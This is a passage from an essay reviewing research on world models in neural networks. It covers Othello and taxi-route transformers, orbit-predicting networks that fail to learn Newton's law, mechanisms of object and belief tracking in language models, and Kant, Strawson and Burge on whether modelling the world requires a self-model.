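Some of the low scores are hard to interpret. A model trained on shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn that makes the trip longer, but the distinction test counts that as a failure to accept a legal continuation. The same problem arises when the championship model gives a low probability to a legal but bad move. The random-walk taxi model is a fairer case, since its training data contained all kinds of legal turns. It told different places apart almost perfectly, but in half the cases it failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. That test is also strict, because a pair of routes fails if the model accepts even one continuation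 after one route but rejects it after the other.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, using real streets wherever they could. The result contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan. The model's mistakes were therefore not just random errors by a system that had learned the right map.

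Detours disrupted the shortest-route model much more than the random-walk model. During a trip, the experimenters sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid trips from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 93% of trips with half of its turns replaced. In Othello, the model trained on championship games produced legal games 70% of the time with 1% of its moves replaced, and 1% of the time with 10% replaced. The model trained on random games never fell below 96%.

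This last result bears on whether tracking requires a self-model. The experimenters replaced the network's own moves without marking the replacements in the input. The network still tracked the board, without distinguishing its own moves from theirs. It didn't need to distinguish them, because the legal moves in Othello depend on the discs and whose turn it is, not on who chose the earlier moves. The network therefore tracked state well with no self-model in any useful sense, though it did so in a game where it received every move and nothing was hidden.

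The reason random data worked better is less clear. The random datasets were also much larger. Othello-GPT had 20 million random games but only about 112,000 championship games, and the taxi models had 91 million random walks but 2.9 million shortest routes. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because a model as large as the random-walk model scored only 0.05 on compression after training on 31 million varied shortest routes. Random behaviour probably helps because it covers positions that good players avoid and turns that sensible drivers don't take.

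Large language models of the time had similar trouble with a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns the law behind them. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

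F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

They then *fine-tuned* the network, which means training it further on a small new dataset, to output the force on a planet. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force is a simple function of the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. Next they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave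 a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The strange formulas came from a search fitted to the network's force predictions, not from laws found inside the network. The search returns the best short formula it can find for any set of numbers, so if the predictions follow no simple law, the formula is likely to look strange. The five formulas show that the force predictions were inconsistent, but they don't show how the network predicts orbits.

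The task was also hard because a light planet and a heavy planet that start from the same place at the same speed follow almost the same orbit. The orbit therefore gives almost no information about the planet's own mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force readings from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths depend on both masses, but the search returned another wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

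Learning the law from text didn't solve the problem either. The researchers gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. These models, all since superseded, had surely read Newton's law many times, so they had failed to recognise that it applied.

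The same study includes a new test of Othello, on networks the researchers trained themselves. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked how it labeled other move sequences. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained one also tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal next moves.

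Learning to predict moves helped a great deal, however, when the new task was a real question about the board. After fine-tuning to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. These results fit together if the network represents squares separately, because that would help it count discs but do little to help it learn a random label for the whole board. The poor score on random labels is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the network doesn't represent the board.

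Architecture made some difference in a simpler task, where the hidden state was one of five positions on a line. In the same-state test, an LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78 and the transformer scored 0.48. The recurrent networks had no such advantage in Othello.

### Which changes recover the law

Sometimes the data can't identify the law, however much of it there is. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare two possible laws of attraction. Under one, the pull weakens with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law. Under the other, it grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. In suitable units,

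a = 1/r² or a = r.

At distance 1, both laws give a pull of 1. A planet circling at distance 1 and speed 1 moves identically under both, so even an endless, perfect recording of its orbit can't show which law is true. Releasing an object from rest at distance 2 can distinguish them, because the pull there is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the object's distances under the two laws differ by about 0.14. With noisy measurements, it may take several releases to be confident.

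Vafa and colleagues trained their network on varied elliptical orbits, in which the distance to the sun changes, so it had more information to learn from. But a network can predict an ellipse without computing any force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *From Kepler to Newton*, a direct reply to the orbit study, by making three changes to the training.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues examined the published network, they could recover the coordinates from its token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly will struggle to compute distances, let alone a force that depends on distance, so they used ordinary numbers as coordinates instead. With this change, small errors built up as the network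 continued an orbit from its own predictions, and planets ended up in the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much more stable.

After these two changes, a network that had access to the last 100 positions still did not represent the force precisely. Probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. When they limited the network to the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

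The standard approximation for motion over a short time step Δt shows why the limit matters:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. A network given only two positions has only the acceleration left to work out, but one given 100 positions can fit a curve to them and extend it.

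This result answers the claim that transformers can't represent Newton's law, but the network needed help from its design. The two-position limit builds in an important piece of physics, that earlier positions don't matter once the last two are known. Every simulated sun also had the same mass, so the network never had to infer it. The evidence comes from probes. Liu and colleagues did not edit the represented force to see whether the predicted orbit changed, or repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed. In an earlier success, Lemos and colleagues (2023) built in even more physics by including Newton's laws of motion in their network's design.

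The networks with longer windows also predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler over Newton in this setting unless someone intervened. The Keplerian solution is still a world model, because it has a state (an ellipse and the planet's place on it) and a rule for how that state changes (the planet moves along the ellipse). But the rule covers only orbits like those in training. It can't be used to predict the motion of an object released from rest, which Newton's law predicts as easily as it predicts an orbit.

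### The best arguments on each side

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) accept that language models represent some facts about entities and space, but object that nothing in next-token training forces these representations to be consistent or to change correctly as events unfold. Their experiment is weak support for this objection. In a game defined by written rules, trained agents won about 79% of the time and language models about 11%, but the agents received the game's state directly, while the language models had to work it out from text.

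The objection is also too strong as stated, because next-token training penalises inconsistent tracking that makes later predictions worse, though only in situations the training data contain. The taxi and championship results give sceptics a better argument. People mostly write about what is sensible or interesting, just as good players mostly make good moves. If ordinary text resembles championship games more than random ones, a language model could predict it well and still lose track of the facts when something unusual happens.

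Optimists can reply that researchers can find the causes of the failures and often remove them. The Othello network that failed on championship games had the same architecture as the one that succeeded on random games. The orbit network mapped space badly because of how its designers turned coordinates into tokens. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the successes, since a network trained only on legal games gave the right moves for impossible boards. The optimists have the better case for small worlds and broad data. But none of these experiments shows whether ordinary text is broad enough, so they can't settle the matter for language models.

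### What "emergent" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from using "emerged" to mean several things. In the weakest sense, a world model has emerged if the state is present in the activations and training never supplied it as an answer. Nearly all the networks here meet that standard to some degree, including the championship model, whose probe read 91% of squares correctly. That model still collapsed after a few moves were replaced, so the presence of the state doesn't guarantee that a model is robust.

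A stronger claim is that the network *causally uses* the state. Editing experiments have shown this for Othello-GPT, but nobody has yet reported such an edit for the force in the two-position orbit network.

A system can use a world model that is incomplete. The random-walk taxi model had information about its location and could usually recover from a detour, but its routes did not fit any possible map of Manhattan. Completeness also depends on what the world model is supposed to cover. The Keplerian network's model is nearly complete for predicting orbits but not for predicting other kinds of motion.

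The most demanding standard is robustness outside the training distribution. Othello-GPT trained on random games met it for replaced moves and impossible boards. The larger Othello transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained learned random labels for whole boards no better than an untrained network did. This standard matters most for a system that has to follow an invented story about a key and a box, because the story may contain events that nobody has written about before. A probe trained on ordinary stories can't establish this robustness, so the test has to include the unusual events.

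## How language models track objects and people through a text

A researcher can test tracking in ordinary language by inventing a short story, keeping a list of where everything is, and asking a language model about the story. Much of the evidence on tracking in language models comes from such stories.

### The boxes task

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the test that many later studies build on. The model reads a story about seven boxes with up to twelve events, the same kind of story that Tang and colleagues later gave to their models. It then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and its answer is correct only if it names every object in that box and no others.

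In 2021 Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes on two language models that read about beakers of coloured liquid, and the probes got the state of about 75% of the beakers right. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of the data consisted of easy cases. An instruction affected at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start, and many others were "empty", which a word like "drain" indicates. On the remaining cases, the probes were right 3.1% of the time.

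On the boxes task, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained mainly on text, mostly repeated the opening list. A GPT-3.5 model did much better, and still gave a box's exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven changes to it. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a large amount of computer code. Some had also trained on human feedback, but one that had not still outperformed the GPT-3 models, so code looked like the more likely cause. Kim and Schuster suggested that tracking is unusually important in code because writing or predicting the next line depends on the variables' current values.

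OpenAI had published little about how those models differed, so the comparison was loose. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared pairs of open models in which the second was the first with further training on code. Code Llama clearly outperformed Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder outperformed DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were small for the 7-billion Llama model and for Gemma. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, though some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. Instruction tuning helped the models without extra code training and had mixed effects on the code models. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, correctly gave the contents of 64.9% of the boxes that at least one event had changed.

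These results suggested that tracking required billions of parameters and training on a great deal of code. But Kim and Schuster had already found a sign that ordinary pretraining supplied part of the ability. When they trained T5, a much smaller model, directly on box stories, it became nearly perfect on new stories of the same form. The same network trained from random weights learned little more than to answer that the box was empty.

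### Ordinary stories and smaller models

Box stories read more like programs than narratives, and most people would want pen and paper to follow one. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore wrote templates for short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet in the basket and puts the wallet in the box with the pen. The question is where one of the objects ended up.

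The stories came in five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects and four places. Forty-eight people read stories from the first four levels, with 40 seconds for each story and 15 seconds to answer. On some trials they recalled the place, and on others they chose between two options.

People were right 75.3% of the time when they had to recall the place and 79.3% when they could choose. From the first level of complexity to the fourth, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on recall and from 89.0% to 76.0% on choice. The main difficulty seems to have been the number of things to follow rather than ordinary forgetting, even though harder stories are also longer. People did no better on objects that appeared late in a story than on those that appeared early, and complexity still lowered accuracy after the analysis allowed for an object's position.

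The researchers gave the models a similar pair of tests. In the explicit test, the models had to name the place. In the implicit test, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two endings. In one story, Emma puts a wallet in a bag and then moves it to a box. She later takes the wallet from the box in the right ending and from the bag in the wrong one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

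In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, accuracy on the implicit test rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Like people, the smaller models did worse on complex stories. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, stayed close to 100% at every level of complexity.

To test whether models were relying on which objects usually go where, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel", or with things that cannot be put in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that on the original stories.

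In OLMo 2, another open model family, instruction tuning raised accuracy on the explicit test by as much as 52.4 points. It did not improve accuracy on the implicit test, and the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The natural interpretation is that prediction had already taught the models to track, and instruction tuning taught them to give what they tracked as an answer. This may also explain the gains from instruction tuning on the boxes task, which requires a written answer in a particular format.

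Pythia succeeded with 410 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 7 billion that earlier work had found necessary. It was trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary language, while DeepSeek-Coder, the 7-billion-parameter model that succeeded in the earlier work, was trained on 2 trillion tokens of code. Much of the earlier requirement therefore probably came from the boxes task rather than from tracking itself.

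The two figures measure different achievements. Choosing the likelier of two endings is much easier than listing everything in a box, so there may be no single model size at which tracking appears. Some endings also contained clues. In the wallet story, the right ending returns the wallet to the bag, while the wrong one moves it to a basket that the story never mentioned, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring words already in the story. The published examples with three places don't have this flaw. The models also had the full text available when they answered, while people worked under a time limit. And because the training data of both model families included some code, the study can't show that tracking would emerge without it.

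### How a model works out what is in a box

Tang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in CodeLlama-13B. At the end of the question, their probes could read the contents of the queried box but not the contents of all the boxes. Other probes accurately identified which objects the story had mentioned, so the network had information about the other objects but had not sorted them by box.

The accuracy of nearly 90% on the queried box overstates the model's knowledge, because most objects in a story are not in that box. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were correct. The researchers also tested whether the network updated a box's contents as it read each event. At the box number in each event sentence, the probes found only 29% of the objects then in that box, and 13% of those they reported were correct. The network seemed to combine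 the useful information only after the question.

To see how it comes together, take a story with fewer boxes than the real ones:

*The pen is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1, the ring and the coin are in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 2. Remove the coin from Box 2. Box 2 contains the*

The next word should be "ring" or "watch". Each attention module in a transformer contains several *heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens independently of one another. Tang and colleagues traced the effect of the opening list and of the "put" sentence through a chain of heads, and studied removal separately. Applied to this story, their account runs as follows:

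1. As the network reads the opening list, heads at each box number connect the box with the positions of its objects in the text. This connection is called *binding*. For Box 2, the positions are those of "ring" and "coin".
2. The sentence about the watch adds another binding to Box 2. Mostly different heads do this, but they play much the same role.
3. The sentence about the coin leaves a mark on the word "coin" that means roughly "removed".
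4. When the question names Box 2, heads look back to earlier mentions of Box 2 and collect the positions bound to it. They collect these in parallel and don't replay the events in order.
5. Heads in later layers use the positions to find the objects themselves and raise the probability of their names. The mark on "coin" pushes that word down the ranking, by a route that the researchers could not trace.

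Tang and colleagues found signs of removal both at the word for the object and at the number of the box. Erasing the signal at the object often made the model predict the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. So the model uses a signal that amounts to "the coin is gone", when it should be "the coin is gone from Box 2". Removing an object from a different box also made the model rank that object lower among its predictions, though the effect was weaker.

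This makes no difference in the standard boxes task, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object and a coin that has left its box can't be confused with another coin. But the mechanism should fail when two boxes contain the same kind of object or when the order of events matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three such cases and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object. The table adapts these cases to the coin example.

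| Event | Where a coin should still be | Error rate, CodeLlama-13B | Error rate, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is in Box 2, but the story says to remove it from Box 0 | Box 2 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 2 each contain a coin, and the one in Box 0 goes | Box 2 | 56% | 27% |
| The coin leaves Box 2 and then goes into Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The instruction in the first row makes no sense, and a reader might reasonably think the writer meant Box 2, so the other two rows are better evidence of a fault in tracking. Among the stories the model had got wrong, erasing the mark in one layer of CodeLlama restored the coin to the model's answer in 73% of those with two coins, but in only 24% of those where the coin was removed and then returned. In stories where the coin returns, the model also has to put the removal and the return in the right order, and erasing a mark can't do that.

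CodeLlama-13B tracked objects poorly. With no examples in the prompt, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after one change, so the circuit experiments used cases in which at least its first word was right. With two examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B did much better, at 91% after one change and 57% after seven. Probes of this model showed the same split between the queried box and the rest of the described world. It also made fewer of the predicted errors, and almost none in the stories where the coin returned. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may no longer make the remaining errors.

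This partly answers whether ordinary text is broad enough to teach tracking that holds up in unusual situations, which the game and map experiments left open. In most writing, a removed object stays gone for the rest of the passage, so a general "removed" mark predicts well. Passages with two coins in different boxes are rarer. The larger model's results suggest that training can at least partly correct the shortcut.

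None of the steps involves a self-model. The bindings and marks refer to words in the story, and the errors occur because the model records a removal without recording which box it applies to. A system that knew much more about itself would make the same errors if it stored removals in the same way.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

One could object that a model has little reason to update the whole scene after each event when a story contains many separate events. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested a simpler case with a single change. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to identify what is in R.

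A model could update its record at the swap, so that R now goes with the sock. It could also keep the original pairs, store the fact that R and S have changed places, and look up S when someone asks about R. If it had updated the whole record, copying its activations from just after the swap into another run should change the answer about every affected box. In Gemma-2-9B, this had only a limited effect, on the box that the question was about. Copying the activations from the point where the model gives its answer had a stronger effect that was consistent across all three boxes.

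Oh and Demberg then found that 38 of the model's 672 attention heads did most of this processing. With only those heads intact, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Oh and Demberg also copied one group's attention pattern from a story that required a different lookup. This raised the score of the object stored at the other location in the original story but barely affected the score of the object named in the second story. The heads in that group therefore passed on where to look, and other heads retrieved the object.

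Llama models also applied the swap when they reached the question, though the details differed. Oh and Demberg got consistent results with more boxes and with an extra, irrelevant swap. They did not test a chain of swaps that all affect the answer, where the theoretical limits on a fixed number of layers would begin to matter.

### What the characters believe

Some facts in a story are about what people think. If Anna puts the key in a box and leaves, and Ben moves it to a drawer, Anna will look in the box when she comes back. To predict this, a reader needs to know both where the key is and where Anna last saw it. Psychologists have used stories like this, called *false-belief tasks*, since 1983 to study when children begin to understand that other people can be wrong. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others think, want or know.

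*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of what characters know. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If the question is what a character believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob.

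The network gives each character, object and drink an internal label for its place in the order, such as "first character" or "second drink". One copy of the label stays with the stored information, and another goes to the place where the model will use that information. Attention then matches the two copies to retrieve the information, a pattern the researchers call a *lookback*.

The model makes two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla and the cup. It has already stored the labels "second character", "second object" and "second drink" together at the word "coffee". In the first lookback, it matches the labels for Carla and the cup against the stored ones and retrieves "second drink". In the second, it uses that label to retrieve the answer, "coffee". On this account, Bob and the cup produce no match, because no drink in the story carries the labels "first character" and "second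 object".

Activation patching gave evidence for the last step. The researchers took activations from a similar story with different drinks, in which tea came first and was the answer, and put them into the original run at the final token. When they did this in layers 34 to 52 of the model's 80, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both. The patch had carried over the label "first drink", and the model had used it to look up the drink in the original story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by then.

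A sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla changes what Bob knows. The model seems to create another label for this relation and use it to bring Carla's information into the answer about Bob. Patching only the sentence about observation could change the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer could change it after layer 31. In between, the researchers had to patch both, as one would expect if the model had to match two copies of the label. They are less sure exactly what the model retrieves with this label.

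In these stories a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, so the test is mostly about ignorance rather than false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a set of stories that includes false beliefs. Each experiment used 80 stories for which the model had already given correct answers, so the results describe how the model succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

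Language models have often misjudged what a character believes because they misjudged the physical situation, including what the character can see. This can happen even when a model handles beliefs well. In a well-known test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. In 2023 Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 passed tests like this one but failed after small changes that removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work that traced many of these errors to weak world models. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out what the change implied, for example that the person could see inside.

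### Whether tracking beliefs needs a model of one's own

People may understand others partly by imagining themselves in the same position. A system that worked this way would need some representation of its own point of view before it could adjust that view for Anna. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) appear to have found such a representation in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They used stories like one in which Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she isn't looking. They trained one set of probes on whether a statement about the milk was true, and another on whether Noor believed it.

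Many attention heads in Mistral-7B carried the first kind of information. A smaller group in the middle layers carried the second, with more than 80% accuracy. The information about belief influenced the model's answers. Pushing the activations towards "Noor believes it, but it is false" raised accuracy on one set of false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered it from 95% to 85% when the character's belief was true.

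Zhu and colleagues say their first set of probes reads the model's own belief, the "self" in their title. But those probes were trained only on labels for whether a statement was true in the story. Any fully informed reader's beliefs would match those labels, so the experiment can't separate the model's own view from the facts of the story. Separating them would require a story that withholds a fact from the model. Suppose Anna looks into the box, but the narrator doesn't say what she sees. Anna then knows what is in the box, and the model doesn't. A representation of the model's own knowledge would have to differ from both the facts and Anna's belief.

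Even without a self-model, a language model represents facts and characters' beliefs differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports that the representation of what is true stays fairly stable when the wording of the prompt changes, while the representation of what a character believes varies more, even with changes that shouldn't matter. One explanation is that the model has to work out the facts anyway, and working out a character's belief takes an extra step.

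That extra step may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found that a group of attention heads in the middle layers detects when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and heads in later layers retrieve the answer. The same heads contribute to tasks about false photographs. If someone photographs the key in the box and Ben then moves the key to the drawer, the photograph is out of date in the same way as Anna's belief, but there is no mind whose perspective one could take. They leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

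*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) compared models' reasoning about other minds with their tendency to claim to have minds themselves, which safety training is meant to suppress. The two were separable in both the models' behaviour and their internal representations. This is weaker evidence on whether tracking facts requires self-awareness, because a model could represent what it knows without ever claiming to be conscious.

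Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model needs to represent itself to follow the beliefs of people in a story. It needs to track the facts and who saw what, and to keep outdated facts separate from current ones. Conversations may be different because the model is one of the participants. If a user says "I've already told you where I put the key", the model has to account for what the user thinks it knows, which requires some representation of itself as a party to the conversation.

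### Correct answers without a running record

In the box stories, language models seem to work more like a shopkeeper who keeps the receipts and adds them up when someone asks than one who updates the balance after every sale. Both methods can give the right total, so a test with questions only at the end can't distinguish them.

A probe that reads the state after every sentence can do the tracking itself, which makes it a weaker test of the language model than it appears. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to recover each object's location throughout stories in which people walk between rooms and carry things. One decoder recovered 98.1% of the locations from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. But this decoder had its own memory, identified what changed in each sentence, and applied a built-in rule that an object moves with its carrier.

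Liu then gave the same kind of decoder only the model's input vectors for the words of each sentence, before any layer had processed them. This decoder was just as accurate, at 98.5%. Those vectors can't contain a record of the story so far, so the decoder must have built the record itself. When Liu removed the decoder's memory but kept the rule about carrying, accuracy on the model's activations fell to 46.2%. This is consistent with the model keeping no complete record at the end of each sentence, though a different probe might still find one.

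The implicit test with Emma's wallet doesn't settle the matter either. A model can look up the wallet's location when it reaches the words "Emma picked up the wallet from the", just as it does when someone asks directly where the wallet is.

The errors with coins came from a faulty way of combining the events. A model could combine them correctly but do so only after the question appears. Whether such a model has a world model depends on how much of the state a world model must represent at once. The model represents the queried box and uses that representation to answer, but it may never represent the whole scene.

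A system that relies on looking back at earlier text can't do so once that text is no longer available. It may also miss a consequence if no later sentence or question prompts it to work it out. For example, it may fail to infer that the box someone is about to ship is now empty.

Tang and colleagues found that the removal signal at the box number, which would be the right one to use, weakens as more events follow. Models can make up for this by keeping a written record of the state as they go. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps helps because each signal then has to last for only a short stretch of text.

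## Arguments that modelling the world requires modelling oneself

Nothing in the box and belief experiments pointed to a self-model, but experiments on a few networks can't show that every system could work without one. Some philosophers argue that a being must have some awareness of itself to think about an objective world, and researchers who study artificial agents make related arguments about prediction and action.

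The arguments support conclusions of different strengths. A self-model might be necessary for a task, it might be useful but not necessary, or training might tend to produce one whether or not the task needs it.

### Kant and the "I think"

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), Immanuel Kant asked what a mind must do to have experience at all. Part of his answer is that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. In outline, the argument runs:

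1. To experience an object such as a house, a mind must combine many representations, such as views of the door and the windows.
2. The senses don't deliver these representations already combined, so the mind has to combine them.
3. It can combine them into one experience only if they belong to one subject, who could think of each of them as "mine".
4. So any mind that experiences objects must be able to attach "I think" to its representations.

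Kant concluded that people must be able to think about themselves, not that they constantly do. Someone lost in a book meets this condition if they could stop and think "I am reading".

The argument's weak point is the step from representations belonging to one subject to that subject being able to think of them as its own. A computation can combine several views of a house without containing anything that amounts to the thought "these are mine". Kant wrote that a representation the "I think" could not accompany would be impossible, or at least would be nothing to me. If only the second, weaker claim is true, a mind could contain and use representations that its owner could never notice.

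Kant's method was the *transcendental argument*, which starts from the fact that people have experience and infers what makes it possible. He thought it could establish necessary truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* describes the core of the method, in modern terms, as inference to the best explanation. Such an argument becomes weaker if someone can explain how people can have experience without appealing to the "I think".

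### A program built on Kant's conditions

Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, treats Kant's theory as the specification for a computer program. The program takes a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a theory that explains it, made up of objects, their properties and general rules. It connects objects and events with a few basic relations. In Evans's notation, a key's move from a box to a drawer would be

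succ(in(key, box), in(key, drawer)),

where "in" means that one thing is currently inside another and "succ" means that one situation follows another.

The theory must also meet several *unity conditions* that Evans takes from Kant. One requires a single largest container that holds every object at every moment. Another requires a causal rule behind every change, so the program must find a rule that explains the key's move. With these rules, it can predict later readings, reconstruct earlier ones and fill in gaps.

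*Making sense of sensory input* (2019), an earlier paper on the engine, reports that the engine did much better than neural networks in a range of domains. Its performance fell noticeably when the researchers switched off any one of four unity conditions, so these conditions help it make sense of its input.

Evans's engine has no representation of itself. Kant distinguished *synthetic unity*, the connection of representations into a whole, from *analytic unity*, the ability to attach "I think" to each of them. Evans tried to build only synthetic unity. He reads Kant as saying that analytic unity depends on synthetic unity. If tracking a world required self-awareness, synthetic unity would have to depend on analytic unity, and the engine looks like a counterexample to that.

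A Kantian could reply that the engine just manipulates symbols, and only the programmer takes them to stand for a world. Rousse's *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* describes a reflective kind of self-consciousness in which a subject takes a stand on how things are, judges that stand by standards of truth, and revises it for reasons. The engine doesn't do this. But if Kant's argument is about this kind of self-consciousness, it concerns what it takes to be a thinker, and a system could answer every question about the key correctly without being one.

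The engine also had an easier task than Kant's subject. It received the whole sequence at once, so it never had to recall anything, and its input already showed which readings came from the same sensor over time. Evans plans a version that perceives some of its own activity and has to construct a theory of that activity. Running both versions on the same sequences would show whether this theory improves the engine's predictions about other things.

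### Strawson's observer and Burge's reply

Peter Strawson, in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), tried to keep what was sound in Kant's argument while dropping the account of how the mind assembles experience. Much of his argument runs from self-consciousness to an objective world, as a reply to sceptics. He also held that the two depend on each other, and the direction that matters here is from an objective world to self-consciousness:

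1. To think of something as an objective thing, one must be able to think of it as existing whether or not one perceives it.
2. This requires a distinction between how things are and how one experiences them.
3. To draw that distinction, one must be able to think of one's experiences as one's own, as a single path through the world.
4. So thought about an objective world requires self-consciousness.

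Evans describes a robot whose camera surveys the different parts of a large house, receiving one image after another. The robot can't tell from the images alone whether they show one unchanging house or a scene that changed from moment to moment, but it can if it knows how its camera moved. This is why robots that build maps as they explore usually estimate their own position too.

The robot's estimate of its own position is a minimal self-model, and the robot can use it without having the concept of an experience. The estimate is also useful only to an observer whose point of view changes. A language model that reads about a key and a box has no camera, so it cannot confuse a camera's movements with the key's.

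Tyler Burge made a more general reply in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He argued that Strawson, Davidson and many others wrongly assumed that an individual can represent objective things only if it can also represent the conditions that make this possible, such as the difference between appearance and reality. His counterexample is *perceptual constancy*, the ability to perceive a property as the same while sensory stimulation changes.

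Size constancy is a simple case. For an object of width s at distance d, the angle it takes up in the eye is roughly

θ ≈ s / d.

A box half a metre wide takes up about 0.25 radians at a distance of 2 metres and 0.125 at 4 metres. A visual system that combines the angle with an estimate of the distance gets half a metre both times. Burge's argument can then go as follows:

1. A perceiver with constancies represents properties of things in its surroundings, and not just the stimulation of its senses.
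2. Vision science explains constancies by processes inside the visual system, and the perceiver doesn't have to represent how these work.
3. Many animals, including some arthropods, have constancies but have no concept of experience, error or self.
4. So a creature can represent an objective world without representing the conditions for doing so.

Burge distinguishes representing something objective from representing it *as* objective. Strawson may be right that people need some self-consciousness to think "the box would be there even if I weren't looking", but a bee doesn't need that thought to see where a flower is, nor does a system need it to report where a key is. Burge's evidence is about perception, so it doesn't directly settle Davidson's question of what belief requires.

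### Davidson and the missing coin

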